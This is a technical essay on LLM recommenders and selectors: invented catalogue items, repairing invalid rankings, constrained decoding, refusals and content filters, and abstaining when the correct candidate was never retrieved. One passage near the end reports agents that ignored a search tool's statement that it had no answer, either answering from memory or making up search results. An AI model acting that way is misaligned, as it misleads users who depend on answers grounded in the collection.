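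*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check product titles against a catalogue. Each request contained ten titles with eight possible matches each, and for each title the model had to give the number of the match, or 0 if there was none. In a check of 1,390 titles, the model skipped 1.0%, all in 7 of the 139 requests. The program had treated every skipped title as "no match", so Ravikumar estimates that about 190 of the study's 18,833 verdicts did not come from the model. Putting several queries in one request saves money, but the program then has to check that it received an answer to each.

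### Names from memory

The checker was only a tool in that study. Its main question was how often models recommend items that a catalogue doesn't contain when they have no candidate list. Four models each received the last 30 items in a user's history and wrote ten recommendations from memory. They did this for about 300 users of each of three catalogues: 62,423 films, 150,346 local businesses and 890,874 toys and games. These are the shares of recommendations that were not in the catalogue:

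| Model | Films | Businesses | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6% | 12.9% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% | 14.4% | 50.6% |
| Mistral Large | 2.0% | 11.6% | 49.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.7% | 38.7% | 61.0% |

Ravikumar suggests that the models have memorised film titles, which appear all over the web, but not the names of obscure toys. Some of the titles may belong to real toys that aren't in the catalogue, but a shop can't sell those either. The figures are a good reason to show the model a list, but they don't predict how often a model would give an answer that isn't among eight candidates listed in its prompt.

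Even without a list, a prompt that referred to the catalogue reduced Llama's rate for the businesses from 12.9% to 1.5% and Claude's from 14.4% to 8.9%.

These rates are hard to measure because models often write a title slightly differently from the catalogue. Ravikumar labelled 201 recommendations by hand and compared several automatic matchers with the labels. Exact matching found only half of the titles that were in the catalogue. A popular fuzzy rule gives a perfect score when all the words of one title appear in the other, so a catalogue entry shortened to "Wooden Train" would match "Wooden Train Station with Lights" (an invented example). When applied to the whole toy catalogue, this rule found matches for 93.8% of the recommendations, although only 48.9% were in the catalogue according to the hand labels. The rule would therefore give an invention rate of about 6% when the true rate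 was about 51%. A stricter rule that also considers title length can miss titles that are in the catalogue, such as the film *Seven* when the model writes "Se7en". The reported rate for the same toy recommendations varied by more than a factor of ten depending on the matcher.

This problem doesn't show up in the usual accuracy score. A matcher that accepted every title would have an F1 of .78, slightly above the stricter rule's .76. Ravikumar therefore chose the Claude checker, whose overall rate was closest to the hand-labelled rate. On toys, it misjudged 22% of titles, but its errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out, so its rate was only 1.3 points off. The checker is accurate enough for estimating a rate, but not for deciding whether a particular answer is valid.

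A selector that replies with names has the same matching problem on a smaller scale. If the model writes "England", the fuzzy matching rule gives a perfect score to both the country and the football team. Having the model reply with a candidate's number instead removes the need for matching.

*SRBench* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked eight language models to recommend items by number and measured how often the numbers didn't exist. The rate was below 3% in 43 of 48 tests, but it reached 16.6% for GLM-3-turbo on beauty products and 17.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 on businesses. These rates are weak evidence of how reliably a model picks from a list, because the models had no candidates to choose from. The prompt contained the user's history and the range of valid numbers, such as 1 to 32,488, and any number in that range counted as valid, so the test mainly measures whether a model stays within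 the range.

### Repairing a ranking

Suppose the model has to rank eight candidates and replies with [3] > [7] > [3] > [21]. A program can turn this into a complete ranking, much as RankLLM does:

1. Extract the identifiers and ignore any other text: 3, 7, 3, 21.
2. Delete identifiers from outside the list: 3, 7, 3.
3. Keep only the first occurrence of each candidate: 3, 7.
4. Add the missing candidates in first-stage order: 3, 7, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8.

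The reply contained one identifier that was not in the list and one repeat, and it left out six of the eight candidates. The repaired ranking is valid and looks like any other, but the model ranked only two candidates and the retriever ordered the other six. If candidate 1 is the right answer, it comes third only because the retriever had put it first.

The program should therefore count the faults before it repairs them, because the ranking score may not reveal them. In the RankLLM tests, GPT-4o-mini omitted candidates in 28% of its replies with the RankGPT prompt and in 76% with the APEER prompt. After repair, the average nDCG@10 was .611 with RankGPT and .605 with APEER. Perhaps the model mostly left out irrelevant passages, whose order hardly mattered. But even a model that returned nothing would score .393 after repair, the same as BM25, and someone who saw only that score might conclude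 that the model ranked poorly when its output was actually invalid.

The share of replies that contain a fault and the share of candidates it affects are both worth logging. In the example, the only reply omits six of the eight candidates, so the rates are 100% and 75%. Reporting both rates would have avoided the ambiguity in the 2023 counts.

Repair is riskier when the system returns only one candidate. If the reply to a request for a ranking is [21] > [3], deleting 21 makes candidate 3 the winner, although the model ranked 21 first. If the whole reply is [21], changing it to 2 or 1 would be a guess. In both cases it is safer to treat the reply as invalid and ask again.

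### Labels, instructions and retries

The simplest way to prevent invalid answers is to number the candidates and have the program convert the model's chosen number back into a name or database ID. The model then has very little to copy. The labels should not resemble anything in the candidates' text. Scientific papers often contain reference marks such as [21], which a model might copy by mistake, so a label like C3 may be safer.

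The program should also use labels whose alphabetical order matches the first-stage order, for example by adding leading zeros, as in p02. Gruber found that Google's interface for decision models sorts the options alphabetically before the model reads them, which would put p10 before p2.

Clear instructions help too. In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-4.1 produced usable recommendations in 712 of 1,000 runs with a short prompt. A longer prompt that specified the format, gave an example and forbade any other text raised this to 998. The longer prompt also described the items in the user's history, so the format instructions may not account for the whole improvement.

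For the remaining faults, the program can check each reply and retry if it is invalid. If 2% of replies are invalid and attempts are independent, one retry reduces that to 0.04% and adds only 2% more calls. In practice, more faults remain, because a prompt that caused a fault once is likely to cause it again. The second request should therefore differ from the first, for example by pointing out the fault, listing the candidates in another order or going to another model. If the retry also fails, the program needs a fixed rule, such as returning the retriever's first candidate or passing the query to a person. At 50,000 queries a day, even a 0.1% failure rate leaves 50 queries a day for this rule to handle.

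### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding makes an out-of-list answer impossible. Before the model chooses its next token, the program sets the logit (the model's score) to minus infinity for every token that can't lead to a valid answer, which reduces the token's probability to zero. If A is the set of allowed tokens and z(t) is the logit of token t, the probability of an allowed token becomes

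p(t) = e^z(t) / (sum of e^z(u) over all tokens u in A)

Suppose there are eight candidates, and the model would give "9" a probability of 70%, "3" 20%, "7" 6% and the other six valid numbers 4% together. The mask removes "9" and divides the remaining probabilities by their total of 30%. Candidate 3 now has 67%, candidate 7 has 20% and the others share 13%. The reply is valid, but 67% far overstates the model's confidence in candidate 3, which was originally 20%. If the program has access to the original probabilities, it should log how much of the total went to valid answers. A low share, like the 30% here, suggests that without the mask the model would have given an answer that isn't in the list.

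Names usually have several tokens, so the program stores the valid names in a prefix tree, which branches wherever two names diverge. After "England", the tree might allow "cricket", "national" or the end of the name. Restricting tokens this way can force the model into an answer it would not have chosen. If it starts to write "England women's football team" and that team isn't in the list, the mask allows "England" but rules out "women's". The model then has to complete a listed name that starts with "England", even if a candidate with a different first word would have been a better choice. Single-token labels avoid this problem.

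Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Out-of-Domain Recommendations in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, used such a tree for a whole catalogue. They trained Llama-3-8B to write special tokens at the start and end of each recommendation. Between these tokens, one version can write only titles from the catalogue. A second writes a four-part code for the item, restricted in the same way. A third retrieves the item whose embedding is closest to the model's internal state, instead of writing it. On three datasets of games, films and toys, none of the versions recommended an item from outside the catalogue. The design guarantees this result regardless of how well the model chooses.

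A prefix tree doesn't prevent repeats, because the model can write the same valid title twice. For a ranking, the program also has to remove each candidate from the allowed set once the model has ranked it. If the model continues until the set is empty, the ranking will include every candidate.

### A valid answer can still be wrong

The audit by Mishra and colleagues shows that guaranteeing valid output can do little for accuracy. They ran the same prompts with free output and with output restricted to valid labels. With labelled examples only, 16.4% of Mistral-7B's free replies on the manifesto data were unusable. The restriction eliminated these, but F1 fell by .002. Either the model could not classify those sentences well, or the restriction spoiled about as many right answers as it added.

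Across all prompts and test sets, the restriction changed F1 by between −.016 and +.003 for Mistral-7B and between −.028 and +.029 for Llama-3.3-70B. Llama's largest losses and gains all came from the reports on US protests, and whether the score rose or fell depended on the prompt. Mishra and colleagues note that the restriction can also change replies that would have been valid without it. A builder should therefore compare accuracy with and without the restriction, even when unrestricted output is rarely invalid.

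Restricting the model to the list also rules out correct answers that the retriever missed. In the earlier example of a system that uses its list only as a hint, such answers added 6 points of accuracy, which the restriction would remove. A system of this kind should let the model answer freely and then look the answer up in the full collection. A selector that must return one of the candidates loses no correct answers to the restriction, because it can't use an answer from outside the list.

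### Refusals and content filters

Decision models write no text, so they can't invent, repeat or omit a candidate. But a model can refuse a request, and the provider can block it. In Gruber's tests, GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4% of the queries, and Google's content filter blocked 6.8% of those sent to Gemini Decision 1. Words in the candidates triggered the filter, although the candidates came from well-known public test sets. Both models received all the candidates for a query in one request, so a single passage could make the whole query fail.

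Repeating a refused request doesn't necessarily help. GPT-6 Luna refused again on each of four retries. Changing the request is more promising. On the programming questions in BRIGHT, Luna refused 16 queries with the candidates in first-stage order and 9 with them shuffled, and the two sets of queries only partly overlapped. The format can matter even more. In a pilot on SciFact, Luna refused 19 of 300 queries when a single request contained a separate yes/no question about each passage, with the passage's text inside the question. It refused none of them in either of the two formats that Gruber later used.

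If each candidate is sent separately, a block removes only that candidate and not the whole list. When the request for a single candidate kept failing, Gruber ranked that candidate below all the others. This rule is reasonable unless the right answers are the ones most likely to set off the filter, as they might be in a search of criminal cases or medical records. Refusals also cluster on certain topics, so even if the average rate is low, the rate on one subject can be much higher, and it helps to check each type of query separately.

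Gruber gave every refused or blocked query a score of 0. This makes sense for comparing models, because leaving these queries out would reward a model for refusing hard ones, and substituting the first-stage order would credit it with a ranking it never produced. But a live system would normally fall back on the first-stage order, so a builder also needs a score that includes the fallback to estimate the quality users would get.

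## What to do when the right answer was never retrieved

If the retriever missed the right answer, every candidate in the prompt is wrong, and the only good reply is that none of them fits. Selectors often pick one anyway, and because the pick is on the list, checks for invalid output can't catch it.

### Why the model picks something anyway

Probabilities over a fixed list show only how the candidates compare with each other. Suppose a model gives three candidates scores of 11, 10 and 9. Dividing each e^score by the sum of all three gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 give the same probabilities, although all three candidates fit much worse. Without an option for "none of these", the candidates' probabilities add up to 100% even if every candidate is wrong.

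Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, gave three decision models lists of tools, passages or legal articles that contained no right choice. The models gave their top choice an average probability between .49 and .87, depending on the model and the task. A program that accepts any answer above .5 would have accepted many of these wrong choices.

A model that writes text could say that none of the options is right, but a multiple-choice prompt implies that one of them is, so the model tends to name the most plausible one. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) tested models that answer questions about videos and found that removing the right answer barely lowered the models' confidence. They gave the option "None of the above" almost no probability.

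The right answer can be missing from the list because the search didn't retrieve it from the collection, which is the missing-answer case, or because the collection doesn't contain it. Polat and colleagues separate these cases and study only the first. For example, a match report may mention a teenage player who has no Wikipedia entry. No search of Wikipedia will find one, but a better search could find a national team that BM25 ranked 40th. The selector can't distinguish the two cases, because its list contains only wrong candidates in both.

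### Offering "none of the candidates"

*LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) was an early demonstration of the problem. The researchers gave models ordinary classification questions, then deleted the right option and asked again. They tried three prompts: one listed "none-of-them" as an option, one told the model to reply "none-of-them" if no option was correct, and one didn't mention that the right option might be missing. For the third, people read the replies to see whether the model had objected or supplied a right answer of its own.

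These are the shares of correct replies on questions about children's stories, with four options, and on bank customers' queries, with 77 labels:

| | Stories, GPT-4o | Stories, Claude 3 Opus | Stories, people | Bank, GPT-4o | Bank, Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right option listed | 98.7% | 98.3% | 100% | 69.4% | 65.8% |
| Deleted, "none" as an option | 80.2% | 49.8% | 96% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
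| Deleted, "none" in the instructions | 80.4% | 62.2% | 97% | 6.2% | 5.3% |
| Deleted, "none" not mentioned | 41.3% | 60.3% | 93% | 1.6% | 2.0% |

Deleting one bank label leaves 76 others, and some are close in meaning, such as the labels for pending and unrecognised card payments. The models almost always chose one of these. A retriever produces similar lists, because it returns whatever most resembles the query.

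Newer models do better but still make this error. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right option from 1,118 mathematics questions that originally had ten options. The prompt told the models to abstain if no option was valid. The last column counts only questions that the model had answered correctly in every run with the right option present:

| Model | Wrong picks, all questions | Wrong picks, questions it could solve |
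|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.2% | 45.5% |

The two columns are close, so lack of knowledge explains little of the error. Mathematics may also be a favourable case, because the model can work out the answer and check whether it is listed. On 340 questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option 46.5% of the time, though those questions also had fewer options.

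The wording of the instructions mattered more than the stated penalty. Gemini 3.0 Flash picked a wrong option on 31.2% of the questions it could solve when the prompt contained only the scoring rule, and on 9.1% when the prompt also included a warning that there might be no valid option. Changing the penalty for a wrong pick from half a point to two points hardly affected any model. But a right answer earned four points, so guessing was worthwhile whenever the model estimated its chance of being right at more than 11% with the small penalty, or 33% with the large one. A model that was nearly certain its pick was right, or nearly certain it was wrong, had no reason to change its reply when the penalty changed.

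Models notice a missing answer much more easily when the other candidates are unrelated to the query. When Munot added a "none of the above" choice, the three decision models selected it for 93% to 100% of lists of random choices, 79% to 88% of lists of passages that came with the question, and only 7% to 37% of lists of ten legal articles, none of which had been violated. The legal test also measures legal judgment, but image models show the same pattern. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), two models abstained almost perfectly when the wrong options came from unrelated fields. When the options were similar dog breeds and the prompt included no class names, one of them abstained only 3.8% of the time. A builder who tests abstention with random wrong candidates will therefore see much better results than the live system can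 achieve.

Offering "none" also has a cost when the right answer is present. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, asked questions about long passages and removed two answers out of every five. In one format, the model matched five questions to a shared pool of options, and the instructions allowed it to leave a question unmatched. In the other, each question had its own short list that included "none of these":

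| Model | Wrong picks, pool | Wrong picks, printed "none" | Needless abstentions, pool | Needless abstentions, printed "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7% | 10.3% | 20.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27.8% | 12.0% | 14.4% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 69.8% | 24.2% | 4.6% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.3% | 52.2% | 0.0% | 10.9% |

The second format reduced wrong picks for all eleven models in the test but increased needless abstentions for ten of them. The formats differ in more than the printed option, so these changes can't be attributed to that option alone. All the models answered with little or no reasoning.

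The tradeoff depends on how often the right answer is missing. Suppose the retriever misses it for 100 of 1,000 queries. At Gemini 3.6 Flash's rates, the second format would prevent about 16 wrong picks and add about 113 needless abstentions. Some of those 113 would have been wrong picks anyway, but a builder with a good retriever should still check how many right answers they would lose by offering a "none" option.

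### Abstention in entity disambiguation

In the entity-disambiguation tests by Polat and colleagues, the missing answers came from real retrieval failures, and the model could reply "None of the candidates". These are the results for GPT-5.4-mini, converted to counts per 1,000 names:

| | BM25 | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Right entry missing from the list | 96 | 49 |
| Model notices and abstains | 43 | 17 |
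| Model picks a wrong entry | 53 | 32 |
| Share of missing answers noticed | 45.3% | 35.0% |
| Share of abstentions that were right | 75.0% | 59.1% |

The counts are approximate because the last two rows are simple averages over nine test sets. With either retriever, the model also abstained needlessly on roughly 10 to 15 names per 1,000.

The encoder missed about half as many entries, but the model detected a smaller share of those misses. The encoder's near-duplicate candidates may explain this, and the names that a strong retriever misses may also be harder for the model.

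Some abstentions are difficult to grade. For "CHINA" in the football report, the model replied that no candidate matched. Polat and colleagues discuss this as a needless abstention, but they print seven of the 16 candidates, and none of those seven is a football team.

They also report a score that rewards correct abstentions:

(right picks + correct abstentions) / (right picks + correct abstentions + ½ × errors)

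The new score counts a correct abstention as much as a right answer, and treats wrong picks and needless abstentions as errors. The encoder's candidates beat BM25's on ordinary F1, 88.5 to 86.3, but BM25's lead on the new score, 90.7 to 90.1. Polat and colleagues call the BM25 configuration their strongest, but the reversal is weak evidence about which system is better. BM25 misses the right answer more often, which gives the model more chances to earn credit by abstaining. A retriever that always failed, paired with a model that always abstained, would score 100% without answering a query.

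Based on a rough estimate from the ordinary scores and the abstention rates, the encoder's system would give users about 20 to 30 more correct answers per 1,000 names than BM25's, with about as many wrong picks or slightly fewer. It is the better choice unless the encoder costs too much to maintain. A report on a system that can abstain should therefore count right answers, wrong picks and abstentions separately, so that readers can weigh each by its consequences.

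### When abstaining pays

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs W and an abstention costs A. If the model's pick is right with probability p, answering costs (1 − p) × W on average. Abstaining is cheaper when A is less than that, which means when

p < 1 − A/W

If a person can resolve an uncertain name for $1 and a wrong link costs $5 to find and repair, the system should abstain whenever p, the probability that its answer is right, is below .8. If abstaining costs as much as a wrong answer, it should never abstain. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) expresses the same rule as a score with a threshold τ. A right answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one scores −τ, and an abstention scores 0. The expected score for answering is p − τ, so the system should answer when p is above τ.

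The probability p that the model's choice is right has to account for the chance that the list doesn't contain the answer. If that chance is 10%, and the model is right 95% of the time when the answer is listed, p is .9 × .95, or about .86.

The costs also show whether a model's existing abstentions are worthwhile. Each abstention costs A and each correct one avoids a cost of W, so the abstentions save money if the share that is correct exceeds A/W. With BM25, 75% of GPT-5.4-mini's abstentions were correct, so they save money as long as an abstention costs less than three quarters as much as a wrong answer.

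The difficulty is estimating p. Asking the model how confident it is worked badly in Ravikumar's catalogue audit. Four models rated their confidence in each recommendation from 0 to 100. Across the twelve combinations of model and catalogue, average confidence stayed between 67 and 86, while the share of recommendations that were in the catalogue ranged from 39% to 99%. Ravikumar then discarded the least confident recommendations, using four cut-offs for each combination. The share of invented items fell by at most 1.65 percentage points, and in 18 of the 48 tests it rose.

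The models in that audit had no candidate list, and they may have rated how good a recommendation was rather than whether the item existed. But a more specific question didn't reliably help. When the prompt referred to the catalogue of local businesses, Claude's average confidence fell from 67 to 53 even though its recommendations became more accurate.

Probabilities from a decision model are more promising. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) found that Jev's choice probabilities were well calibrated, though usually a little too high. Those tests don't cover missing answers, so the list still needs a "none" option. The program should accept the best real candidate only if its probability reaches the cut-off. For example, if that candidate has a probability of 45% and "none" has 30%, the candidate ranks first, but with a cut-off of 80% the program should abstain.

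The probability of "none" also depends on how often "none" was right in the calibration data. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a correction that multiplies the reported odds of "none" by the ratio of the odds that "none" is right in live use to the same odds in the calibration data. Suppose "none" was right for 30% of the calibration lists but is right for 5% of live ones. A reported probability of 40% has odds of .67. Multiplying by (.05/.95) / (.30/.70) gives odds of .08, or a probability of about 8%. The correction assumes that the two sets of lists are otherwise alike.

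A builder who chooses the cut-off on labelled queries doesn't need exact probabilities. In *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) chose the cut-off that produced the fewest wrong decisions, counting accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones equally. If the builder knows the harm from each wrong answer (W) and each abstention (A), it makes more sense to minimise W × wrong answers + A × abstentions. The builder can choose a cut-off this way for any number that tends to be higher for right picks, such as the gap in score between the two best candidates.

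The program should apply the threshold for abstaining itself, because models only loosely follow a threshold given in the prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a stated threshold of only 10%.

### Testing abstention

When retrieval is good, an ordinary test set contains few queries whose right answer is missing. If 30 of 300 queries lack the right answer and the model notices 45% of those cases, the margin of error on that rate is about 18 percentage points. The builder can create more cases by deleting the right answer from other queries' candidate lists and adding the retriever's next candidate to keep the length the same. These cases are probably easier than real failures because the retriever had found their answers, so it is best to report the two groups separately.

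In document search, incomplete labels create a more serious problem. A common shortcut treats a question as unanswerable if the retrieved list contains none of the documents labelled as relevant. But a better retriever finds more relevant documents that nobody has labelled. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) gives the example of a question about why glucose meters don't react to other sugars. A retrieved document explained that the enzyme in the meter reacts only with glucose, but it was labelled not relevant. The shortcut would therefore count a correct answer based on this document as a failure to abstain.

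They tested the shortcut on 858 questions from conversations, with four retrievers. A language model judged whether the first five documents supported the reference answer:

| Retriever | nDCG@10 | Lists without a labelled document that still held the answer | "Unanswerable" labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, latest question only | .18 | 28% | 68% |
| BM25, whole conversation | .44 | 45% | 44% |
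| BM25 with expanded queries | .55 | 68% | 18% |
| The same, plus embedding search | .59 | 72% | 10% |

(The last column leaves out lists that only partly supported the answer.)

The exact figures depend on the judge. A separate check by Claude Opus 5.5, which didn't see the labels, found a fall from 70% to 21%. A small model also answered 62% to 67% of the disputed questions correctly with the retrieved documents but only 1% without them, so the documents did contain answers to most of them. On a second benchmark with human labels, the share of "unanswerable" labels that were correct fell from 72% to 50%.

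The shortcut can also lead a builder to choose the wrong signal for deciding when to abstain. With BM25 and the whole conversation, the retriever's top score appeared to predict unanswerable questions better than the answering model's probability did. When Kochergin and Konovalov judged the documents by their content, the model's probability predicted them better.

As with other retrieval errors, it is worth reading a sample of these lists by hand before trusting the labels.

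### After an abstention

The simplest next step is to search more widely. In the ZELDA tests, BM25 had the right entry in its first eight candidates for 87.2% of names and in its first 16 for 90.4%, so doubling the list added about 3 names in 100. A different kind of retriever may add more, since it is likely to fail on different names. With BM25 and GPT-5.4-mini, only about 5% of names would need this second search, so it can be slower and more expensive. The new list should keep the best few candidates from the old one, because the model sometimes abstains when the right entry is already there.

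A second search can fix only the failures that the model flags. If the search found the right entry for half of the 43 names above and the model then picked correctly 90% of the time, the system would gain about 19 right answers per 1,000 names, but the 53 wrong picks would remain.

If the query lacks the words that the right answer contains, rewriting it may help more than retrieving more candidates. For "CHINA", a language model could read the report and search for "China national football team". In the conversation tests by Kochergin and Konovalov, BM25 placed a labelled document in the first five for 28% of questions when it searched with the latest message alone. Adding the rest of the conversation raised this to 65%, searching with three expansions written by a language model raised it to 77%, and adding an embedding search raised it to 82%. These gains are for all questions, and the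 right answer is probably harder to find for queries that still fail after a good first search.

An abstention may also go to another model, such as an agent that called the search as a tool. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested what seven agents do when the tool reports that its index can't answer the question. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 usually abstained, and they invented 84% fewer answers without losing accuracy on answerable questions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory, and an agent called Search-R1 made up search results. A direct instruction worked better than an explanation, and a mild warning had no effect. If answers must come from the collection, the program should stop the agent from answering rather than rely on it to obey.

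When the collection has a hierarchy, a less specific answer can be better than none. *Narrow Decision Models* describes a system that sends letters to the right unit of an organisation by moving down the organisation chart. At each level the model can choose "none of these", which leaves the letter with the department it has already reached.

The remaining cases go to a person, who should be able to search the whole collection and not just the rejected list. At 50,000 names a day, an abstention rate of 5.4% would produce 2,700 cases a day before any second search, so staffing may limit how often the system can abstain. If the person finds that the entry doesn't exist, they can add it or record that it is absent, so that nobody has to repeat the search. Someone also has to check a random sample of the names for which the model chose a candidate, because wrong choices among them never reach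 the review queue.
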